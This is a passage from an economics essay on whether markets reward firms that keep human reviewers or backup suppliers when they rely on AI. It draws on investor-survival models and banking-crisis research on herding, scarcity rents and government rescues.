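where $\beta_i$ measures investor $i$'s patience, $p_s$ is the true probability of event $s$, and $p_{i,s}$ is the probability that the investor gives it.

If the true chance of failure is 5 per cent a year and an investor believes it is 1 per cent, the error in that belief, measured as relative entropy, is about 0.041 a year. An equally patient investor with accurate beliefs will eventually hold almost all of their combined wealth. But if the accurate investor discounts the future by five percentage points a year more, the overconfident investor will eventually hold almost all of it, because 0.05 is greater than 0.041.

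Accurate investors also have to wait for a failure. In the simplest version of the model, their wealth relative to that of overconfident investors falls by about 4 per cent in each year without a failure, then becomes five times as large when one comes. They can always keep waiting because the model has no level of wealth below which investors must leave the market. An investor with a thousandth of their former wealth can still buy a thousandth as many contracts, but a firm can't cut its review department to a thousandth of its size and still operate.

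Complete markets are also a demanding assumption. Blume and Easley show that without them, attitudes to risk can matter again and the market may no longer favour accurate beliefs. Even if accurate investors survive, cautious firms may not. An investor who expects the AI to fail could own delegating firms and buy contracts that pay out if those firms collapse. The contracts would protect the investor but wouldn't keep any reviewers employed.

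### What investors should charge for shared risk

Investors could help hedged firms survive until a failure comes by demanding a higher return from delegating firms. They have good reason to do so if failures are shared, because owning many delegating firms then doesn't spread the risk. If failures are separate, an investor who owns many of these firms needs only enough extra profit to cover their average loss.

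The table shows how much more delegating firms have to return than hedged firms in normal years to attract an investor who wants the highest long-run growth. The investor keeps the rest of the money in hedged firms, which never fail.

| Share of wealth in delegating firms | Extra return needed if failures are separate | Extra return needed if failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
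| 25% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 15.4% |

If caution costs 8 per cent, delegating firms can offer investors about 8.3 per cent extra return. Investors who understand that the risk is shared put about 47 per cent of their wealth in delegating firms, which leaves the rest available to hedged firms. If firms failed separately, these investors would have no reason to hold hedged firms. Pricing could therefore sustain caution long before any failure, because it makes delegating firms pay for the risk even in quiet years.

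Whether cautious firms last until the failure comes depends on what investors believe. If investors put the chance of a shared failure at 1 per cent instead of 5, they place about 99 per cent of their wealth in delegating firms. They also need to know which firms are hedged, and that is hard to see from outside.

Investors who care mainly about their relative position may also charge too little for the risk of a shared failure. Frank notes that what a person can buy depends on their wealth relative to that of others competing for the same goods. If a shared failure halves everyone's savings and house prices also halve, a saver can still afford the same house. A fund manager whose clients compare returns with the market average has even less reason to fear a loss that every other fund suffers. By contrast, a family with all its money in one firm has reason to pay for protection even against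 a failure that hits only that firm.

### Learning without exits

Firms may become cautious before they see competitors disappear, because a near miss or a disaster in another industry can raise their estimate of the risk while hedged firms are still in business. But quiet years lower that estimate. Suppose an investor thinks the yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 1 per cent, an average of 3 per cent. After twenty quiet years, the average falls to about 2.2 per cent by Bayes' rule, and the share of wealth the investor would put in delegating firms rises from 73 to 83 per cent. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, even if the true chance is 5 per cent.

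One failure in a comparable industry would then raise the estimate to about 3.7 per cent and reduce that share to 63 per cent. Firms can learn from separate failures every year, but they may see no example of a common-mode failure until nearly all of them have failed. They are most likely to learn early if a fault strikes one country or industry first, and even then other firms have to recognise that they depend on the same system.

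Near misses are more frequent than real failures and so more informative. If there are ten near misses for every real failure, a firm will see about five near misses in a decade but have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no real failure. It is hard to know, though, how many near misses become disasters. A manager who has seen five bad updates caught in time could conclude either that the AI is dangerous or that the safeguards work.

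A warning is most useful to a firm that can expand its hedge quickly. Suppose a firm keeps a few practised reviewers and tested procedures, at a cost of 1 per cent a year, and pays for full review only after a warning. It could wait about 120 years before its relative size fell to 30 per cent. Libby and Ratcliff suggest that organisms able to respond to signals before the environment changes might avoid the evolutionary trap they describe, though they didn't simulate this. For firms, waiting for a warning works only if it comes early enough and the remaining reviewers can train others before their own skills fade.

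The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a warning of this kind, since it interrupted customers' work without putting them out of business. Some companies may have responded by adding a second AI provider, but that doesn't mean they kept anyone who can do the work without AI.

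## What survivors gain: market share, scarcity prices and rescues

A hedged firm that keeps working through a common-mode failure may win some of its rivals' customers, charge more while supply is short, or buy a failed competitor cheaply. Economists use the term "scarcity rent" for the extra profit a firm earns because its rivals can't supply the market. These gains depend on the failed firms staying out of business long enough to be replaced, and governments often prevent that when many firms fail at once.

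Most of the research on this problem concerns banks. Like a firm deciding whether to delegate, a bank can choose between a safe practice and one that earns more until a shared shock arrives. Banks also fail together often enough for economists to compare crises.

### The last bank standing

*Last Bank Standing* (Perotti and Suarez, 2002) studies why a bank would lend prudently when speculative loans usually pay better. A bank that fails loses its charter value, which is the value of the profits it would have earned by staying in business. In the model, this value depends on what happens to the bank's rivals, because a solvent bank that takes over a failed one faces less competition and earns more.

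In a simplified example, two banks can each make speculative loans that earn an extra 4 in a normal year. In one year out of twenty, all these loans default, and any bank that holds them fails. A bank's future is worth 60 if it shares the market and 100 if it has the market to itself.

If the rival is prudent, speculating brings in an average of 3.8 a year and carries a one-in-twenty chance of losing 60, an expected cost of 3, so speculating pays. If the rival speculates, a prudent bank would be the only one left after the shock. Speculating then carries a one-in-twenty chance of giving up 100, an expected cost of 5, which is more than the 3.8 it brings in, so prudence pays. Each bank does best by doing the opposite of the other, and economists call such choices strategic substitutes.

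The result depends on the survivor keeping the market for a while. If the authorities licensed a replacement as soon as a bank failed, each bank's future would be worth 60 whatever its rival did, and both banks would speculate. In an earlier version, Perotti and Suarez (2001) find that a concentrated market does not in itself discourage speculative lending and may encourage it. A temporary rise in concentration after a failure is very effective at discouraging it, and the authorities can admit new banks later to limit the harm to customers.

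*Banks' Endogenous Systemic Risk Taking* (Martinez-Miera and Suarez, 2014) shows that survivors can earn scarcity rents even in a fully competitive market. In its model, regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which can come only from bankers' accumulated wealth. Bankers choose whether to lend to borrowers who would all default in a rare common shock. If the shock comes, the capital behind those loans is lost, and the remaining capital earns more because it is scarce.

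After a long calm period, capital is abundant and bankers expect to gain less from surviving a crisis, so they take the most systemic risk when lending and output are highest. If the same applies to AI, firms in growing industries may drop their hedges partly because each expects to be one of many survivors.

Capital requirements strengthen the incentive to survive because they make capital scarcer. In Martinez-Miera and Suarez's illustration, bankers put an average of 71 per cent of their capital behind exposed loans when the requirement is 7 per cent of lending, and 25 per cent when it is 14. If banks had capital of 100 in both cases, the higher requirement would reduce the most they could lend in calm years from about 1,430 to 710, but raise the most they could lend after a shock from about 410 to 540.

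A regulator might want to relax the requirement after a shock so that the surviving banks can lend more. But bankers who expect this also expect smaller scarcity rents, so they take more risk beforehand. Martinez-Miera and Suarez find that this added risk-taking can cancel some or all of the benefit.

### Rescue when everyone fails

In *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007), survivors also profit from a rival's failure, but banks may choose to risk failing together. Two banks of equal size each decide which of two industries to lend to. They succeed or fail together if they choose the same industry, and their results are independent if they choose different ones. The choice doesn't change either bank's own chance of failure.

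Suppose that chance is 5 per cent. Each bank owes its depositors 100, which the state guarantees, and expects a further profit of 50 if it continues. Outside investors lack the bankers' skills and could make only 30 from the same bank.

If one bank fails, the survivor buys it for 30, the most that outsiders would pay, and gains 20. The regulator allows the sale because it raises some money and leaves the bank with an owner that can run it well.

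If both banks fail, no banker is left to buy them. Selling them to outsiders wastes 20 per bank. A rescue avoids that waste, but the state gives up the 30 it would have received for each bank. Suppose each unit of money the state must raise at short notice does half a unit of damage elsewhere in the economy. Giving up the sale then does 15 units of damage per bank, less than the 20 a sale would waste, so the regulator rescues both banks.

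The table shows what bank A's owners can expect after each outcome if a rescue leaves their ownership intact.

| | Bank B succeeds | Bank B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A succeeds | 50 | 70 |
| Bank A fails | 0 | 50 |

Choosing the same industry as bank B makes the two mixed outcomes impossible. Their probabilities, 4.75 per cent each, shift to joint success and joint failure. The owners exchange a 4.75 per cent chance of 70 and a 4.75 per cent chance of nothing for a 9.5 per cent chance of 50. Copying bank B is therefore worth about 1.4 to them.

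More generally, let $x$ be the chance that a bank succeeds, $v$ its future profit, $d$ the discount at which a survivor can buy its rival, and $s$ the share of ownership that the state takes in a rescue. The gain from choosing the same industry is

$$x(1-x)\,[(1-s)v-d].$$

Banks choose to fail together if what the owners keep after a rescue, $(1-s)v$, is larger than the survivor's discount. In the example, the state would have to take 60 per cent of each rescued bank to remove the temptation. But owners with too small a stake may run the bank for their private benefit. If they need at least half the shares to run it properly, the state can take at most 50 per cent, which is too little to remove the temptation.

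The regulator would do better to announce that it will close both banks if both fail. If the banks believed this, they would choose different industries, and the expected cost to society would fall from 5 to about 3.6. But once both banks have failed, rescuing them is cheaper than closing them, so bankers have no reason to believe the announcement.

### The assumption that reverses the result

Survivors gain from a rival's failure in both models. The results differ because owners in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model can keep part of a bank that fails along with others, while owners in the example based on Perotti and Suarez lose everything.

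We can check this by changing that assumption in each example. If the state never rescues anyone, the 50 in the bottom right of the table becomes zero, and the banks choose different industries because surviving alone is worth more than surviving together. In the earlier example, both banks may speculate if the state rescues speculating banks that fail together. A bank that switched to prudence would give up 3.8 a year for a one-in-twenty chance of having the whole market, which is no longer worthwhile if owners keep more than 40 per cent of their bank's value of 60 after a rescue.

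A bank's incentives also depend on its size. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, when one bank is much larger than the other, the small bank can't afford to buy the large one, so it gains nothing by surviving alone but may be rescued if both fail. The large bank can buy the small one if it fails, and the state will rescue the large bank whether or not the small one fails too. The small bank therefore wants to copy the large one, which wants to be different.

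In Frank's model of two rivals competing for market share, the weaker one has the opposite incentive. If small firms expect a rescue, their safest choice may be to use the same AI model as the market leader.

### How often governments behave this way

There is good evidence that governments treat joint failures more leniently than isolated ones. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Brown and Dinc (2006), who studied large banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s and found that governments were slower to close or take over a failing bank when the country's other banks were also weak. Hoggarth, Reidhill and Sinclair (2004) studied 33 systemic crises between 1977 and 2002 and found that authorities very rarely liquidated banks in them. When a single bank failed, authorities usually looked for a private solution that made shareholders bear the losses.

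It is harder to show that banks fail together because they expect lenient treatment. Jain and Gupta (1987) report that regional American banks followed 24 large banks in lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984. That fits the prediction about small banks, but small banks may also have assumed that large ones knew more, or their managers may have wanted to protect their reputations. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that no direct evidence links lenient treatment to herding.

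Ordinary companies have sometimes received similar help. When Russia tightened bank credit in 1992, firms stopped paying one another, and their unpaid bills grew to more than twice total bank credit. The central bank responded by roughly doubling its direct lending within three months. Hungary and the Czech Republic softened new bankruptcy laws that would have bankrupted many firms. Governments may therefore excuse joint failures outside banking, at least when much of the economy is at risk.

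### Helping whichever bank did best

Philippon and Wang (2023), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that a government can't refuse all help in a crisis. They propose that it compare banks with one another, support the best performers, and close or merge the worst.

In an earlier draft, Philippon and Wang (2021) show that if each bank's support depends only on its own results, no credible rule can prevent all banks from taking as much risk as possible, because the government will want to help them all if they all do badly. If the government instead ranks banks against each other, it can still provide the total support the economy needs, but a bank that took slightly less risk than its rivals is more likely to receive it. This gives each bank a reason to be a little safer than the others.

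It is less clear that the proposal works when firms fail in exactly the same way. If two firms use the same AI model and lose the same proportion of their business, a ranking can't separate them except by luck. But a firm that kept even a small hedge would rank above both, so the reward for hedging when others don't could be large.

Philippon and Wang find that the method still performs well when banks differ in size and connections, as long as the government can direct money to particular banks. Pagel (2022), discussing the paper at a European Central Bank conference, questioned whether the public would accept such a policy. She also pointed out that individuals inside a bank make its investments. A rule that punishes the bank might not deter a manager who has already collected a bonus, or who expects to keep a good reputation because everyone else failed too.

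### Which banks gained in real crises

Two studies appear to disagree about whether crises reward caution. The first, *How does capital affect bank performance during financial crises?* (Berger and Bouwman, 2013), examined how capital affected American banks' survival and market share in banking crises, market crises and normal times over a quarter of a century. Capital helped small banks survive and gain market share in all three, but it helped medium and large banks mainly during banking crises.

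Holding capital resembles bet-hedging for medium and large banks, because it helps mainly in bad years. For small banks, it seems worth having even without a crisis. However, capital is closer to a cash reserve than to human oversight, and well-capitalised banks may also have had better managers.

*Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023) compares each country's five largest banks with the rest, using annual balance sheets from more than 11,000 banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. It defines a crisis as an unusually large three-year fall in bank credit relative to national income, so the failure of a famous bank does not count as a crisis by itself.

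The largest banks typically gained market share in crises, even though they had taken more risk beforehand and lost more. Their share of bank assets rose from about 35 per cent in 1870 to about 70 per cent today, and the aftermath of crises accounts for roughly 40 per cent of that rise. Almost all the long-run increase came through mergers and acquisitions. Large banks took over weaker rivals, as in Perotti and Suarez's model, but the buyers were not especially prudent.

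Updated results in Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann (2026) qualify the finding about risk, because large banks were reckless mainly in countries where they already dominated the banking system. Where the top five banks held at least half of all bank assets, their loans grew 4.6 percentage points faster than other banks' before crises, and their shares then returned 7.7 points less than other banks' shares. Where the top five held less than half, their loans grew 3.7 points more slowly than other banks', and their share returns were about the same.

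Government rescues explain much of the difference in survival. Baron and colleagues looked at listed banks that were among the 20 largest in their country and whose shares had fallen at least 90 per cent from their peak.

| | Five largest banks | Banks ranked 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of banks near failure | 88 | 174 |
| Government saved the bank | 64% | 13% |
| Bank neither failed nor left the market | 78% | 26% |
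| All creditors avoided losses | 90% | 59% |

Subtracting the rescues leaves survival rates of 14 and 13 per cent for large and medium-sized banks, so Baron and colleagues suggest that the two groups would have survived about equally often without them. This is only a rough guide, because some rescued banks might have found private buyers, and without rescues there could have been panic at banks that in fact survived.

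Large banks' deposits were also steadier. Deposit growth was about 13 percentage points lower at large banks whose shares fell by 90 per cent or more than at large banks whose shares fell only mildly. Among smaller banks, the gap was 24 points. The difference between these gaps is only weakly statistically significant. It may also be tied to the rescues, because depositors are less likely to leave a bank they expect the government to save.

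The 2008 crisis provided an example of each model. Washington Mutual, the sixth-largest American bank, failed in September, and JPMorgan Chase bought it for $1.9 billion. In November the government gave Citigroup, the largest, $20 billion in new capital and issued guarantees covering $300 billion of its troubled assets. JPMorgan Chase gained from Washington Mutual's failure, but no one got the chance to take over Citigroup.

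### How capital and size can both help

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Berger and Bouwman compare banks with more and less capital, treating small, medium and large banks separately, while Baron and colleagues compare the largest banks with smaller ones. Caution can improve a bank's chances relative to others of its own size even if being large improves them much more.

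Suppose a careful bank has a 10 per cent chance of coming close to failure in a crisis and a careless one has a 20 per cent chance, whatever their size. According to Baron and colleagues' figures, 22 per cent of the largest banks that came close to failure then failed or left the market, compared with 74 per cent of those ranked 6 to 20.

| | Comes close to failure (assumed) | Fails or leaves the market |
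|---|---|---|
| Careful, top five | 10% | 2.2% |
| Careless, top five | 20% | 4.4% |
| Careful, ranked 6 to 20 | 10% | 7.4% |
| Careless, ranked 6 to 20 | 20% | 14.8% |

Caution halves the risk within each size group, but the careless large bank is still safer than the careful medium-sized one. If the largest banks are the careless ones, a crisis can make carelessness more common across the market even though caution helps every individual bank.

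In the same way, the market could fail to reward careful use of AI. If the largest firms in an industry delegate the most and governments protect them, market shares after a failure may mainly reflect size. Researchers who compare hedged and delegating firms would therefore also need to match them by how likely they are to be rescued.

### What survivors and rescues change

The earlier calculations assumed that hedged firms kept their own business after a failure but took none from their rivals, and that delegating firms recovered none of what they lost. We can relax both assumptions. Let $m$ be the proportion by which hedged firms grow at their rivals' expense, and $r$ the proportion of delegating firms' losses that a rescue or new investment restores. If the failure itself doesn't harm hedged firms, the highest affordable cost of caution is

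$$p\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1+m}{1-(1-r)L_d}\right),$$

where $p$ is again the yearly chance of failure and $L_d$ the proportion of business that delegating firms initially lose. The table uses a 5 per cent chance and a 90 per cent loss.

| Growth of hedged firms | No losses restored | Half restored | 80% restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| One-fifth | 12.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Double | 15.0% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

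Restoring most of the delegating firms' losses affects whether hedging beats delegation far more than letting hedged firms win customers does. If hedged firms doubled in size, the highest cost at which hedging still wins would rise only from 11.5 to 15 per cent, while restoring 80 per cent of the losses would cut it to 1 per cent. Delegation would then win at the usual hedging cost of 1.8 per cent, unless hedged firms also grew by almost a fifth.

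Selection depends on how much business delegating firms keep, not on who owns them. A rescue that wipes out the shareholders may discourage other owners from delegating, but hedged firms gain little market share if the rescued company keeps its customers and operates as before. If a rescue instead required the company to hire reviewers or connect a second supplier, hedging would become more common without any hedged firm growing.

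### Whether hedged firms have room to grow

Suppose hedged firms supply 5 per cent of a market and the others lose 90 per cent of their business. The customers left without a supplier account for 85.5 per cent of the market, about 17 times what hedged firms normally supply. If hedged firms can increase their output by a fifth, they can serve only 6 per cent of the original market. If they instead begin with 80 per cent of the market, the customers left without a supplier account for 18 per cent, and hedged firms can serve nearly all of them by increasing output by a fifth.

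The growth of hedged firms in a crisis is therefore limited by their capacity when they are few, and mainly by the number of customers left to win when they are many. Spare capacity also costs money. If a failure happens once in twenty years, being able to grow permanently by a fifth when it does is worth about 0.9 percentage points of growth a year. If the idle staff and equipment cost more than that, the firm does better to keep its hedge but give up the chance to expand in a crisis.

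Human oversight may be especially hard to expand, because a firm that doubles its output needs twice as many reviewers who know the work, and it may find none to recruit from its failed rivals. A firm that relies on a second AI supplier can probably expand faster, as long as other firms haven't taken that supplier's spare computing capacity.

### Prices, contracts and customers who can leave

A hedged firm that cannot expand may still be able to raise its prices during a failure. Suppose it has sales of 10 a month and spends 1 a year on its hedge. If a failure comes once in twenty years and prices double for a month, the firm earns an extra 10, which is half of the 20 it has spent on the hedge. If the law limits the increase to 10 per cent, it earns an extra 1. If prices double but contracts fix the price of four-fifths of its sales, it earns an extra 2.

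A government may have good reasons to limit prices, especially for food or medicine. But limits that help customers during a shortage also reduce the reward for preparing, a trade-off similar to the one Martinez-Miera and Suarez's regulator faces. The government could pay firms separately to keep reserve capacity, so that they wouldn't need high prices to recover the cost of preparing.

Scarcity prices can also benefit firms that weren't cautious. A delegating firm with something left to sell can charge the same high price, as Western Digital did after the Thai floods. Scarcity prices therefore give hedged firms the largest advantage when their rivals have stopped completely.

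Long contracts can also keep customers with a failed supplier. If contracts last three years and end at evenly spaced dates, about a twelfth come up for renewal during a three-month failure. Hedged firms with only 5 per cent of the market would have to more than double in size to serve all of those customers, but they would grow by only about 2 per cent if they already had 80 per cent of the market. Contracts that let customers leave after a long interruption would allow more of them to switch, and penalties for late delivery would increase delegating firms' losses.

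Customers also need to be able to switch before the failure ends. A company that needs three months to move its records to another supplier will probably wait out an interruption like the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5. It may pay a hedged firm for temporary help and then return to its original supplier. Temporary work brings profit, but it raises the hedged firm's long-run market share only if the firm can reinvest that profit or persuade some customers to stay.

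### Whether failed firms can find new money

Scarcity rents last in Martinez-Miera and Suarez's model because banks can raise capital only from bankers' own wealth. AI-dependent firms may be able to replace lost capital much sooner. If a software update caused the failure and the supplier has repaired it, an investor may see a sound company that is temporarily short of cash. The investor could put in new money before hedged firms have hired anyone.

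A rescue is more likely if the failed company still has its customers, data and trained staff, and less likely if the failure revealed that its products had been wrong for years, since the company may face compensation claims of unknown size. Silent errors could therefore be worse than outages for firms that delegate work to automation, even though an outage stops more work on the first day.

Hedged firms also need finance to hire staff or buy failed rivals. If many firms fail, the survivors may not have enough money to buy them all. In a companion paper to *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer find that the best policy is to provide liquidity to surviving banks so they can buy the failed ones. This makes rescues unnecessary and weakens the incentive to herd. A similar policy for AI failures would be to lend to firms that were still operating so they could take over their failed rivals'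 customers.

### Rescue, excuse or repair

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the state rescues firms when outsiders would run them badly and rescue money is cheap enough. An AI failure could easily meet both conditions. If the AI will work again next month, a hospital group or insurer that delegates work to it is worth far more open than closed, and a short loan may be enough to keep the firm going. A government would find it hard to refuse that loan, especially if patients or policyholders had nowhere else to go.

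Failed firms' customers are most likely to have no other supplier when hedged firms are rare. If hedged firms supply only 5 per cent of a market, they can't replace their failed rivals, so the government has a strong reason to rescue those rivals. Hedged firms could therefore lose the advantage of being rare just when it should be greatest. If they supply 80 per cent, the government can more safely let the other firms close. An industry may be able to keep selecting for caution while it still has plenty of hedged capacity, but may get rescues instead once it has lost most of it.

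Governments can also excuse failed firms without giving them money. A regulator might extend a reporting deadline because nearly every company has missed it, or decide not to fine insurers for paying claims late. A hedged firm that met the deadline would have paid for its reviewers without gaining an advantage over its rivals. Excuses are easier to grant than loans because they don't require a budget, so firms may expect them even when they don't expect a rescue.

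Applying Philippon and Wang's approach would mean giving emergency loans and public contracts first to the firms that kept the most service running. This might work for hospitals or delivery companies, whose output is easy to count. It would be harder to apply to firms whose AI gave wrong answers, because a firm that kept processing claims incorrectly could look better than one that noticed the error and stopped.

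If the fault lies in a shared model, the most effective help might be for a government to pay for engineers and computers to repair it, rather than support individual firms. The repair would restore every delegating firm that used the model, whether or not it had kept a partial hedge. Philippon and Wang's condition that support must reach particular firms would not hold, and delaying the repair to punish careless users would also harm their customers.
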